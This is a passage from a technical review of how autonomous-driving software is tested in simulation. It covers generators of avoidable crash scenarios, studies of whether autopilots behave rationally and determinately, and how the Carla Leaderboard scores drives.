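None of these counts shows how many crashes the ego vehicle could have avoided. If a scripted vehicle cuts in illegally 30 m ahead while driving 10 m/s slower, it is at fault for the crash that follows, but an ordinary driver would have braked in time. A generator can therefore improve its tests by restricting the surrounding vehicles to behaviour that would not put them at fault, or by checking that the ego vehicle can still avoid a crash.

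### How ScenePilot measures whether a crash is avoidable

*ScenePilot*, which researchers at the University of Macau presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trains surrounding vehicles to cause crashes that the ego vehicle could have avoided. Every 0.1 seconds, it computes a solvability score σ from the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle attacking it.

The score starts from the safe distances in RSS, the rules that Karimi and Duggirala tested with Carla's autopilot. Those distances allow for a reaction time and assume gentle braking, so they would class many avoidable near misses as unsafe. The researchers remove the reaction time and let both cars brake at their assumed limits. A car at speed v_r behind a car at speed v_f then needs a gap at least as long as the larger of

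v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f) and (v_r − v_f)²/(2(a_r − a_f))

where a_r and a_f are the braking limits of the rear and front cars. The expression on the left compares the points where the two cars stop. The one on the right ensures that they do not touch while still moving, and it matters only if the rear car is faster and brakes harder.

The experiments use limits of 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 4 m/s² for the others. At 15 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 37.5 − 12.5 = 25 m. A similar calculation gives the clearance it needs sideways. The score is then

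σ = 1 − √(f_x² + f_y²)

where f_x and f_y are the missing shares of the required distance, lengthwise and sideways. If the gap is 15 m instead of 25 m, f_x is 0.4. With a sideways shortfall of 0.3, σ is 0.5. With shortfalls of 0.8 and 0.6, σ is 0, which marks the boundary, and a negative score means that the crash counts as unavoidable. The calculation also gives credit for swerving: if the cars would meet lengthwise first, it reduces the sideways shortfall by the distance they could still gain before contact.

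The score is a useful filter, but it doesn't prove that a crash was avoidable. It considers only two vehicles, so it can count a crash as avoidable even if the only way out leads into a wall or a third car. The method of combining the two shortfalls is also chosen for convenience and isn't derived from how cars move.

The braking limit errs in the other direction, because it is lower than the 6 m/s² at which Apollo can brake. Braking at that rate would reduce the required gap in the example from 25 m to about 6 m. *ScenePilot* therefore treats some crashes as unavoidable that Apollo could prevent. This makes its tests fairer to the ego vehicle, but they are close to the limit of moderate braking rather than the car's physical limit.

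### Training the attacking vehicle

A small neural network estimates how close the ego vehicle is to a crash, learning from the simulations as they run. It discounts later crashes by 5% per step, so a certain crash 1 second away has a risk of about 0.6, and one 3 seconds away about 0.2. Because crashes are rare, the network would learn almost nothing from most steps. The researchers therefore add a term at each step, based on the distance to the nearest attacking vehicle. Over a whole run these terms cancel out except for the starting value, which the program adds back.

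The training objective is

maximise J_φ subject to J_σ ≥ ε

where J_φ and J_σ are the sums of the risk and solvability scores over a run, with later steps counting slightly less. The threshold ε sets how far the traffic should stay from the unavoidable region.

A limit on the sum alone would let many easy moments offset a few impossible ones, and the crash may depend on those few. The program therefore checks every step. If σ is below the threshold at the current or next step, the program adjusts the attacking vehicle's behaviour to make the situation more solvable. Otherwise, it adjusts it to increase the risk.

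During training, ε cycles through eight values from 0 to 0.35. In a sample of the scenarios, 37.6% of runs ended in a collision when ε was below 0.1, 10.7% when it was between 0.2 and 0.3, and none at 0.35. The threshold ε works as a difficulty setting, and its physical meaning is clearer than that of the aggressiveness α in the lane-change game.

### ScenePilot's results

The researchers used SafeBench, a benchmark in the Carla simulator. It has eight traffic situations, including lane changes, unprotected left turns and red-light running, with ten routes each. For every route, they trained the attacking vehicle for 3,000 runs against one ego controller and kept the ten most dangerous runs. They then replayed these runs with three controllers.

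The ego vehicle crashed in 89.3% of the *ScenePilot* replays, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best of the seven other generators. SCENGE, the method behind the generated left turn with the scooter, reached 82.0%, and the older generators reached between 58% and 68%. Excluding the last 0.8 seconds before each crash, *ScenePilot* also produced a smaller share of unsolvable moments than ChatScene.

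The high crash rates depend on weak controllers. All three receive only four inputs: the distance to the next point on the route, the speed, the turning rate, and whether a vehicle is in front. They therefore cannot detect a car approaching from the side.

A second experiment included better autopilots. The researchers generated 100 left-turn cases against Carla's autopilot and replayed them on seven systems. The table compares the crash rates with those for KING, an earlier generator.

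| Ego vehicle's software | KING | ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV, end-to-end, with exact positions from the simulator | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser, end-to-end, with raw sensor data | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent, rule-based | 77% | 77% |
| TD3, four inputs | 20% | 57% |
| SAC, four inputs | 60% | 79% |
| PPO, four inputs | 96% | 88% |

With 100 cases each, the difference between 9% and 11% could easily be chance, but the difference between 0% and 15% is unlikely to be. The cases transfer to autopilots that were not used to generate them, which is valuable for a tester who cannot train against a commercial autopilot. But crash rates of 11% to 16% are a much better measure of the method's power against a reasonable autopilot than 89% is.

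The best evidence that the crashes were avoidable comes from retraining. The researchers trained one of the weak controllers further on generated cases from eight routes per situation and tested it on the other two. Its crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's cases. Since the retrained controller avoided crashing in most of the tests, most of them must have a safe response, regardless of their σ values.

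However, part of the improvement may come from the controller driving less. The researchers picked the version with the fewest crashes among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They set this minimum because long retraining can teach a controller to just stop. Most of the dangerous encounters come after the 30% mark, and a controller that arrives late may miss them altogether.

Training takes about 15 hours per traffic situation on a server with two graphics cards, or five days and 240,000 runs for all eight. A new road layout requires new training. Neither score measures realism, so training doesn't reward the attacking vehicle for driving like a person.

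### Keeping the generated traffic realistic

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the attacking vehicle's movements from those a human driver might plausibly make. Its model works like a language model but predicts movements instead of words. Its vocabulary is 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate, and it learned from recorded traffic how likely each is in a given situation.

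Twice a second, the program takes the 20 most likely movements and predicts where each would lead. A second network, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, estimates whether the ego vehicle could still avoid a collision from there. Among the movements that would still let it avoid one, the program picks the one that brings the vehicles closest together. If there are none, the program picks the movement that comes closest to making a collision avoidable again.

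Cui and colleagues tested the generator on 1,000 scenes from each of two collections of recorded traffic. They first had the ego vehicle follow its recorded path without reacting, to measure the collision rate. Then they let a planner drive it, to measure the solution rate. Together, the two runs check that a car that ignores the traffic crashes but that a safe response exists, as a good critical test requires. The table shows the results for the Waymo scenes.

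| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the avoidability check | 82.7% | 52.7% |

If the collision and solution rates refer to the same scenes, at least 63% of SaFeR's scenes both produce a collision and have a solution, compared with at most 32% of ADV-BMT's. ADV-BMT is therefore the worst source of tests, even though it produces the most collisions. The avoidability check lowers SaFeR's collision rate by only 7 percentage points and raises its solution rate by 34 points.

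Limiting the vehicle to more likely movements makes its driving more realistic but reduces collisions. With the 10 most likely movements instead of 20, the collision rate drops to 20.3%. With 50, it rises slightly to 79.4%, but the vehicle's speeds differ about three times as much from those in the recordings. The choice of 20 is a compromise that depends on this model and these data.

The solution rate is an imperfect measure of test quality because it does not distinguish scenes with no safe response from scenes where the planner made a mistake. SaFeR's solution rate falls when the planner crashes in a solvable scene, which is the kind of case *ScenePilot* looks for. The 13.5% of scenes that the planner failed to solve may therefore include the most informative ones, and separating the solvable scenes from the unsolvable ones would require another check. Also, if the attacking vehicle reacts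 to the ego vehicle, a planner that drives differently meets different traffic, so its success does not prove that the original collision was avoidable.

### Searching for conflicts before collisions

A generator can also find hundreds of crashes that are all alike. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in AV-Fuzzer in *From Conflicts to Collisions*. AV-Fuzzer keeps altering the scenarios in which the vehicles came closest, so it returns to the same kind of near miss and neglects others that could become crashes with slightly different timing.

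Their method starts from conflicts, which occur when two vehicles reach the same place within 3 seconds of each other. A scripted vehicle has a speed and a manoeuvre for every second of the run, and the search works in two stages:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for the scenario with the most conflicts. If the ego vehicle and a scripted vehicle reach the same place between 3 and 15 seconds apart, the algorithm changes the scripted vehicle's speed by 1 m/s up to that point to bring the times closer together.
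2. After five rounds, the program takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions. It slows the scripted vehicle if that vehicle arrives first, and speeds it up by as much as 3 m/s if the ego vehicle does.

The experiments tested Apollo 7.0 on a straight road with two scripted vehicles. Each method had 1,600 runs, repeated three times, and the table gives the averages.

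| Method | Crashes | Types of crash | Runs until the first crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-first search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Collision stage only | 197 | 7 | – |
| Collision stage with random changes | 123 | 4 | – |

The best run of the conflict-first search found 12 types of crash. It found twice as many types as AV-Fuzzer in almost the same number of crashes. On a full city map, the search averaged 13 types, compared with 11 for Legend, a generator that starts from accident reports. Chen and colleagues sorted the crashes into types by hand, using the vehicles' paths and actions, so a different team might get different numbers.

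To limit the scripted vehicles' share of the blame, the search alters a scripted vehicle in Apollo's lane only if it is in front, because a scripted vehicle that hit Apollo from behind would probably be at fault. But the search doesn't check whether Apollo could have avoided the crash. One of its changes cuts the speed of the vehicle in front by up to 6 m/s for a second. Suppose that vehicle has just moved into Apollo's lane 2 m ahead and instantly slows from 10 to 4 m/s. Apollo, also driving at 10 m/s, would hit it within half a second even if it immediately braked at 6 m/s². The 310 crashes may therefore include some that Apollo couldn't have avoided, and a tester would need to filter those out before counting defects.

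### Letting autopilots drive every vehicle

In DoppelTest, which Huai and colleagues introduced in 2023, a copy of the tested autopilot drives every car, so none of the vehicles are scripted. Every car starts from a standstill. A genetic algorithm varies the traffic and selects for scenarios that violate the oracle's rules. Because the same software drives both cars in a collision, the tester does not have to decide which one was to blame. Li and colleagues also used an autopilot for the arriving vehicle in their merge tests.

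The method still finds many copies of the same failure. Li and colleagues report in their review, citing their 2024 paper, that 52 of 330 scenarios generated by DoppelTest ended in accidents, but only 4 of those were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect how the ego vehicle drove.

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, try to generate more varied scenarios. To show why such tests are needed, they give an example in which an autopilot avoids a scripted vehicle, but two autopilots given the same starting points and destinations collide because each adjusts to the other. Their generator, EVITA, counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path, probably because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. It searches for scenarios that have many interactions, differ from earlier scenarios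 in the kinds of interactions, and use as few cars as possible.

On Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions, 14 of them distinct, compared with 30 and 4 for DoppelTest. Collisions count as distinct if they differ in their combination of impact point, relative speed and angle, of which 968 are possible. Li and colleagues defined the term differently, so it is a coincidence that DoppelTest has 4 in both comparisons. One defect can cause impacts at several angles, and two defects can cause the same impact, so to count defects, testers have to trace the crashes to their causes in the software, as Kim and colleagues did for Apollo's planner.

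Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. Their Apollo results do not support this, because DoppelTest produced about as many interactions as EVITA and slightly more kinds of them, yet far fewer distinct collisions. Their results for FrenetiX, a motion planner they tested on motorways and suburban roads, support the conclusion better, because EVITA produced both more diverse interactions and more diverse collisions.

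EVITA needed 76 to 92 seconds to generate each Apollo scenario, so it produced around 500 in 12 hours. This is far less computing than ScenePilot needs for one traffic situation, and EVITA has no attacking vehicle to train. Using fewer cars also makes it easier to find out what went wrong.

Tests of this kind can reveal failures that no single car causes. *Drivora* (2026), a testing platform that can put the same autopilot in several cars, includes an example in which the cars block each other and none can continue. But most drivers on real roads are human. Copies of one autopilot behave alike, so they may avoid conflicts where a human would misread the other car, or brake for each other where a human would not. They also rarely break traffic rules on purpose, so the ego vehicle is rarely tested against a driver who does.

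### Should the other vehicles break the rules?

Li and colleagues argue against letting surrounding vehicles break traffic rules, because testers who allow violations without limits can make any autopilot fail. They prefer conflicts in which the ego vehicle must give way. These produce hard tests with entirely legal traffic.

The argument for including rule-breaking traffic in tests is that real roads contain it. In SaFeR's intersection examples, the attacking vehicle refuses to yield and cuts across the ego vehicle's path, which Cui and colleagues compare to common accidents caused by misjudgement or aggression. An autopilot tested only among law-abiding traffic may never have had to respond to such a driver. Under the RSS safety rules, a car must also avoid any collision that it can avoid without causing another. UN Regulation No. 157 contains a similar requirement, and neither makes an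 exception for collisions that another driver started.

Testers can sometimes find failures without extreme behaviour. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) starts from videos of accident-free human traffic and reports that some of these situations lead autopilots to violate safety requirements. In one example, Apollo has trouble with a slow vehicle. Such tests are realistic, and the human driver's success suggests that a safe response exists, although the generator alters the original situation.

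The objection to unlimited violations is convincing, but it does not justify excluding all violations. A violation is a fair test if the tester judges whether the tested vehicle could have avoided the crash once the violation became visible. At 10 m/s, Apollo needs 17.3 m to stop. If a car running a red light becomes visible when Apollo is 30 m from its path, Apollo has about 1.3 seconds to start braking, and it is fair to count a collision against it. If the car becomes visible when Apollo is 10 m away, Apollo cannot stop in time, and the tester would have to show that swerving or accelerating would have worked before counting a collision against it.

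## What one passed test covers: results from eight autopilots

A hard test case saves work only if a pass on it also covers easier cases. If Apollo merges safely with the arriving vehicle 95 m away and the front vehicle 22 m beyond the merge point, a tester would like to skip the easier test at 120 m and 40 m. In their July 2025 paper, Li and colleagues worked out what skipping that test assumes about an autopilot. They checked these assumptions against their results for four modular and four end-to-end autopilots, and none of the eight satisfied every assumption.

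### Why the step to easier cases needs an assumption

The comparison relies on a criticality order. Take two test cases, t and t′, with the same road layout and the same starting state for the ego vehicle, and let S(t) be the set of responses that are safe in t. Then t is at least as hard as t′ if

S(t) ⊆ S(t′)

Every safe response to t is then also safe in t′. Karimi and Duggirala used the same idea when they added vehicles at an intersection. In the merge, moving the arriving vehicle or the front vehicle further away makes the case easier, as long as the ego vehicle either goes first or stays out of the way. The order does not rank every pair of cases, such as a merge with 120 m to the arriving vehicle and 15 m to the front vehicle and one with 95 m and 22 m.

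Let r(t) be the autopilot's actual response to test t. If the autopilot passes, r(t) is in S(t) and therefore in S(t′), so the same driving would have passed the easier test t′. But the order doesn't guarantee that r(t′), the autopilot's response to the easier test, is in S(t′).

Rationality fills this gap, because a rational autopilot passes every case easier than one it has passed. Rationality is a property of the autopilot's decisions, so calculations about the car or the road can't establish it. Li and colleagues take the term from the principle that a rational agent takes an action if it has information that the action will achieve its goal.

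The critical values are estimates, so Li and colleagues suggest testing several points around them and, if the autopilot is rational, treating everything further out as covered.

### Failures on four road layouts

The results for the modular autopilots come from the 2024 tests of the merge, the lane change and the two crossings. The four end-to-end autopilots went through similar tests later. MILE uses a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. The other three, InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive, combine cameras with a laser scanner and plan a path, which a conventional controller then follows. LMDrive does this with a language model adapted to sensor data.

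The table uses three codes:

- T is a transition failure, meaning a crash or rule violation around the switch from caution to progress.
- I is an irrational failure, meaning a crash or rule violation although the autopilot went first safely in a harder case.
- W is irrational waiting, meaning that the autopilot waited although it went first safely in a harder case.

Percentages are shares of the test cases. "Never goes" means the autopilot waited at every tested distance, even where it had room to go.

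| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield-sign crossing | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | T 0.8%, W 12.7% | T 29.4%, I 3.9% | T 55.4% | T 27.9% |
| Autoware | T 18.0% | never goes | T 61.2% | T 16.7% |
| Carla | T 9.0% | T 17.5%, never goes at two speeds | T 47.5% | never goes at some speeds |
| LGSVL | T 31.5% | T 10.5% | T 58.1% | unsafe at every speed |
| InterFuser | T 5.1%, I 1.7% | T 12.5%, I 3.8% | T 65.5% | T 6.7% |
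| MILE | T 9.5% | never goes | T 60.3% | T 16.0%, I 7.3% |
| Transfuser | T 6.8%, I 4.2% | never goes | T 71.5% | never goes |
| LMDrive | T 2.5%, I 4.9% | – | – | – |

Three of LMDrive's cells are empty because the paper's table and text give different results for them. At the yield sign, for example, the table lists safety failures from both starting speeds, but the text lists them from only one and also reports that LMDrive sometimes took the wrong route.

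The yield-sign crossing was the hardest layout for the other seven autopilots, with transition failures in 47.5% to 71.5% of cases. The term "transition" fits some of these failures only loosely, because Apollo never went first when it started at 15 m/s.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the autopilots, because the two groups were tested under different conditions. The end-to-end autopilots have top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 m/s, so Li and colleagues started them at 0 or 4 m/s and usually placed the arriving vehicle no more than 40 m away. The modular autopilots started at up to 20 m/s, with the arriving vehicle up to 320 m away. A failing range of the same width therefore makes up a much larger share of the end-to-end tests. The critical zone at the crossing also differed, at 20 m long for one group and 24 m for the other.

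Low failure rates can also hide serious faults. InterFuser failed only two of the 30 traffic-light tests (6.7%), both times by leaving the intersection too late. But Li and colleagues noticed that it also drives through when the light is already red. None of the yellow-light tests could reveal this, because going was usually a safe response in them. The red light is the harder case in the criticality order because waiting is the only safe response, although most people would call it the simpler one.

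MILE's failure to change lane also has a simple cause, since it could not do so even without other traffic. It never changed lane in the sweep, which varied both distances up to 520 m. Li and colleagues then removed the other traffic and found that MILE could not pass a stationary vehicle from any distance between 10 and 100 m. It also could not follow a planned route into the other lane on an empty road.

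### How many of the eight are rational?

Li and colleagues conclude that five of the eight autopilots, Apollo and all four end-to-end ones, are not rational. They count only cases where the autopilot had gone first safely in a harder one, so an autopilot that never goes first safely can never count as irrational.

An autopilot also passes a test by waiting safely, and including these passes changes the result. At the merge, Autoware and the Carla and LGSVL autopilots all crashed in cases easier than ones they had passed. With safe waiting included, none of the eight autopilots meets the definition of rational. The narrower count, which excludes waiting, is still useful to a tester who extrapolates only from runs in which the autopilot went first.

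Testers can check for this kind of inconsistency without knowing the critical values by taking a case the autopilot has passed and making a change that should not matter or should only help. In one check, LMDrive merged safely ahead of an arriving vehicle 35 m away. When Li and colleagues added a second vehicle 45 m away, behind the first, LMDrive waited for both. This is mild evidence of inconsistency, because waiting was safe and a careful driver might worry that the second vehicle would hit the first if the first had to brake. The inconsistency was clearer when some autopilots passed a case and then failed it after the testers rotated the whole traffic situation on the map without changing any distance or speed.

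Such checks can replace part of the assumption with a measurement. If an autopilot passes one test and then passes 59 randomly chosen easier cases, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 5% of the easier cases. A sample of that size would probably miss a strip of crashes as narrow as Apollo's at the merge, which covers about 1% to 2% of the tested square.

### Irrational driving or a noisy test?

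The test set-up may have caused some of the inconsistencies. For example, the sensor data varied, so the testers ran each end-to-end case five times.

This randomness probably explains MILE's 7.3% at the traffic light. All those failures occurred when MILE started from a standstill. The tests covered 13 distances with the front vehicle 40 m or more away, and MILE left the intersection too late in 20 of those 65 runs (31%). It passed all five runs at 200 m, so the 11 late exits at longer distances count as irrational. They make up 7.3% of the 150 runs on this layout.

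But if MILE had a 31% chance of failing each run, whatever the distance, the chance of five passes in a row would be 0.69⁵, or about 16%. About two of the 13 distances should then show five passes by luck, and two did, at 200 and 280 m. An autopilot that is unreliable at every distance would explain the results equally well, and the pass at 200 m was probably luck.

The same doubt applies to five of InterFuser's crashes in the merge, each of which happened in one run out of five. A case with a true failure rate of 20% would still produce five safe runs a third of the time, so the "harder" cases that InterFuser passed may have been just as dangerous. In all five crashes, the arriving vehicle failed to stop behind the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle may not have been at fault.

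Chance cannot explain all the results. When the arriving vehicle started level with the merge point in the lane-change tests, InterFuser had to stay in its lane. It did so in all five runs with the front vehicle at 320 m and in all five at 400 m, but at 360 m it drove into the arriving vehicle in all five. A front vehicle that far ahead should not affect a car travelling at 4 m/s.

The modular autopilots' results should be repeatable, but Apollo and Autoware connected to the simulator through a software bridge written by Li and colleagues, who say it only passes data back and forth and does not change the autopilots' internal behaviour. A delay in the bridge could shift a boundary between safe results and crashes by about 2 m for every tenth of a second at 80 km/h. Such a delay is less likely to create crashes between two safe results, and Carla's own autopilot, which needs no bridge, failed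 in similar ways.

A more serious problem is that the criticality order assumes that surrounding traffic follows a fixed course, but the arriving vehicle's autopilot reacted to the ego vehicle. When Apollo started the merge at 15 m/s, the arriving vehicle stopped for Apollo only if the arriving vehicle started close by, so a longer distance did not always make the case easier. Much of Apollo's 12.7% of irrational waiting may therefore be due to the other car's behaviour. Repeating these tests with a scripted vehicle that holds the speed limit would show whether it is.

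### Restarting an autopilot halfway through a manoeuvre

In a passed run, the ego vehicle goes through hundreds of states, and a tester can count each of them as a tested starting point only if the autopilot is determinate. Suppose a determinate autopilot starts in state q₀, meets traffic s₀, …, sₙ and drives through the states q₀, …, qₙ. If it restarts from qᵢ with the remaining traffic sᵢ, …, sₙ, it drives through qᵢ, …, qₙ again.

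An autopilot can be repeatable without being determinate. It can drive identically every time it starts from the same state and still behave differently when restarted halfway through the run.

For example, Apollo stops within 50.0 m when braking from 20 m/s, and it travels the last 20.4 m of that after slowing to 15 m/s. But if a test starts at 15 m/s, Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop. A safe stop from 20 m/s therefore does not cover a test that starts at 15 m/s with an obstacle 20.4 m ahead, and Apollo would hit that obstacle. The distances equivalent to 20.4 m and 31.7 m are 23.6 m and 29.8 m for Autoware, and 13.8 m and 15.8 m for Carla's autopilot.

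The difference arises because the braking rate depends on how long the car has been braking. When Apollo slows from 20 m/s, it is already braking fully by the time it reaches 15 m/s, but in a test that starts at 15 m/s it has to build up the braking first.

Acceleration can produce a crash in the same way. In one yield-sign crossing, Carla's autopilot started at 5 m/s, 11.05 m from the conflict point. The arriving vehicle was 27.6 m away and the front vehicle was 12.6 m beyond. The autopilot accelerated, crossed safely and stopped behind the front vehicle. At 2.7 m into this run, it was driving at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 m away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from this state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the arriving vehicle in the critical zone.

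None of the eight autopilots is determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL's, with its unrealistic brakes, is determinate when braking.

Part of the problem is that the tests describe a car's state by its position and speed but not its deceleration. A car at 15 m/s with its brakes fully on therefore counts as being in the same state as a car at the same position and speed with its brakes off. If the state included the current deceleration, Apollo's braking rules would predict the same stopping distance from 15 m/s in both runs, about 21 m. This may not explain every discrepancy. In another comparison, Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had slowed to it from 30 m/s, while the rules predict a difference of only about 19 m.

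Li and colleagues show that an autopilot is determinate if it computes each state from the previous one by a fixed rule. The simplest example is braking at a constant rate b. Starting from speed v₀, the car's speed v₁ after a distance x₁ satisfies v₁² = v₀² − 2b·x₁. Restarting from v₁ and braking until the total distance is x₂ gives v₂² = v₁² − 2b·(x₂ − x₁) = v₀² − 2b·x₂, the same as braking without a restart. An autopilot that builds up braking gradually can also be determinate if its rule takes the current deceleration into account, but testers then have one more parameter to vary.

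### Covering a range of speeds with a few tests

Rationality reduces the number of traffic distances to test, and determinacy reduces the number of starting positions. Li and colleagues cover the remaining variable, starting speed, by dividing its range into intervals.

Suppose Apollo starts 20 m before a conflict point, an arriving vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h, and the front vehicle is stationary. Under the July 2025 conditions used in the table, Apollo must reach the point before the arriving vehicle and then be able to stop behind the front vehicle. The times and speeds for 5 and 10 m/s are Apollo's published values, and the other figures follow from its acceleration and braking rules.

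| Initial speed | Time to the conflict point | Critical x_a | Speed at the point | Critical x_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.9 s | 64 m | 9.2 m/s | 15 m |
| 7.5 m/s | 2.3 s | 50 m | 10.5 m/s | 19 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.8 s | 40 m | 12.1 m/s | 23 m |

A car that starts at any speed between 5 and 10 m/s takes no more than 2.9 seconds to reach the point and arrives there at no more than 12.1 m/s. It can therefore go first safely from any of these starting speeds if the arriving vehicle is at least 64 m away and the front vehicle at least 23 m away. The 5 m/s start sets the limit for x_a, and the 10 m/s start sets the limit for x_f.

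This combination is stricter than necessary. At 10 m/s, for example, Apollo could also go first with the arriving vehicle at 50 m. The coverage ratio measures the loss:

coverage = covered area / (covered area + missed area)

Both areas lie in the plane of x_a and x_f. The missed area contains the pairs of distances at which going first is safe for some speed in the range, but which the combined limits exclude. For distances up to 320 m, the single interval from 5 to 10 m/s covers about 89%, and splitting it at 7.5 m/s raises this to about 95%.

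The ratio depends heavily on the range of distances. If both distances only go up to 100 m, the same tests cover about 55% with one interval and 80% with two. So a tester can raise the reported coverage by including long distances where going first is easy.

A full sweep of 10 starting positions, 10 speeds and the 4,225 points of a 5 m grid for the two traffic distances takes 422,500 runs. If five runs near the critical values are enough for each starting state, rationality would reduce this to 500. Determinacy would then leave only the most distant starting position, or 50 runs, and testing three speeds instead of ten would reduce the total to 15.

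The calculation also requires that starting faster never makes the car arrive later, reach the conflict point at a lower speed or stop in a shorter distance. Apollo's published tables meet this condition. No autopilot in the study is determinate when accelerating, so none qualifies for the full reduction.

The argument is also incomplete because it shows that a safe response exists at every speed in the interval, but not that the autopilot chooses it. The criticality order compares only cases with the same starting state, so rationality in this sense does not link a pass at 5 m/s to one at 7 m/s. Linking them requires the stronger principle that an autopilot always takes an action it knows will succeed.

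In Apollo's lane-change tests with the arriving vehicle and the front vehicle both at 120 m, the software failed at 5 m/s, changed lanes safely at 10 m/s, and stayed in its lane at 15 m/s.

### Should autopilots be designed to be testable?

Li and colleagues conclude that the necessary safety guarantees seem impossible unless developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. They want a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours of operation for such critical systems. They think rationality is achievable in principle for conventionally designed software, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it for an end-to-end system.

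Sifakis, a co-author of all three studies, restated the argument in September 2026 in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, a position paper that reports no new driving tests. The paper divides rationality into choosing the best available action, treating logically equivalent situations alike, and passing any test easier than one already passed. It rejects the view that AI systems are "good enough" for some uses, and argues against deploying a system where trust is essential if nobody can establish the properties that trust requires.

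Human drivers get a licence after one short test, even though they are not perfectly consistent either. The position paper argues that the driving test works because examiners can assume that a human candidate understands the world, knows the rules and can guess what other drivers intend. A pass by an AI system does not justify the same assumptions. This is a good argument against relying on a short test, but it is less convincing against relying on a record of many millions of miles.

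Using such a record does not require assuming rationality or determinacy, because counting crashes measures how often an autopilot fails, whatever the reason. Whether the record is enough depends on the target. To show with 95% confidence that it meets Li and colleagues' target of less than one failure in 100 million hours, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without a failure, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 miles per hour. At the same speed, the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used amounts to about 27 deaths per 100 million hours. A fleet could therefore be much safer than human drivers and still miss that target by a wide margin. If the target is only to have fewer common crashes than human drivers, road data can already provide the evidence.

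Statistical tests in a simulator can reach rare failures sooner. One method, importance sampling, runs dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic, then corrects the results for the difference. If a situation occurs in one in 100,000 real merges but one in ten tests, each failure in it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Another method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities.

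Li and colleagues accept that these methods reduce the number of tests, but object that many published failure rates come without evidence that the tests match real traffic. Irrational autopilots also cause a problem for importance sampling, which works well only if the tester knows roughly where the failures are. If a situation looks easy and the tester runs it 100 times less often than it occurs in traffic, one failure there counts as 100. The estimated failure rate is then too low until a test finds that failure, and jumps when it does.

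## Which road layouts to test: random routes against a short list

The tests so far cover merges, lane changes and intersections with a yield sign or traffic lights, but a drive across a city also includes roundabouts, sharp bends and junctions a few metres apart. A tester can send the car along long routes and wait for such layouts to come up, or draw up a short list and test each layout thoroughly. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. They compared the results of their critical tests with those of the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark built on long routes.

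### How the Carla Leaderboard scores a drive

The ego vehicle starts from a standstill and follows a fixed route through a simulated town. Carla's own autopilot drives another 100 to 200 vehicles, which start at random places and follow random routes. At certain points on the route, the ego vehicle triggers a difficult situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, cross traffic running a red light or a left turn across oncoming traffic. Version 1.0, which the developers of all four autopilots had used, has ten types of situation from a US government list of events that precede crashes.

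The score is

score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes. P starts at 1, and each incident multiplies it by a penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

Suppose a car completes 90% of its route, hits another car once and runs two red lights. Its penalty factor is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.294, so it scores about 26. A car that breaks no rules but gets stuck for good after 30% of the route scores 30.

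Something similar happened on Town05 Long, one of the study's four sets of routes. MILE finished all ten routes but scored only 10.0, because its penalty factor averaged 0.10. LMDrive scored 27.1, although it left its assigned route six times and got stuck three times. If MILE had collected its penalties at an even rate and stopped permanently halfway through each route, its factor would have been √0.10, or about 0.32, and its score would have risen to 16.

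The table gives the scores on all four sets, which together contain 120 routes and about 125 km of road. The last column shows how many collisions in ordinary traffic, outside the triggered situations, Li and colleagues blamed on the ego vehicle.

| Autopilot | Top speed | Town05 Long | Longest6 | NEAT | Langauto | Collisions it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.0 m/s | 57.6 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 14 |
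| Transfuser | 4.0 m/s | 49.1 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 37 |
| MILE | 6.5 m/s | 10.0 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 57.0 | 14 |
| LMDrive | 6.5 m/s | 27.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 14 |

Transfuser came second on every set, although it caused almost half of the 79 collisions. LMDrive's count of 14 collisions is misleadingly low because it completed only 24% to 54% of the distance on Longest6, NEAT and Langauto. On those three sets, LMDrive and Transfuser both caused a collision about every 3 km, compared with about every 8 km for InterFuser and MILE.

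### Collisions that were not the tested car's fault

Other vehicles caused the remaining 25 of the 104 collisions in ordinary traffic. The score does not account for fault, so a car loses 40% of its score when another vehicle runs into it.

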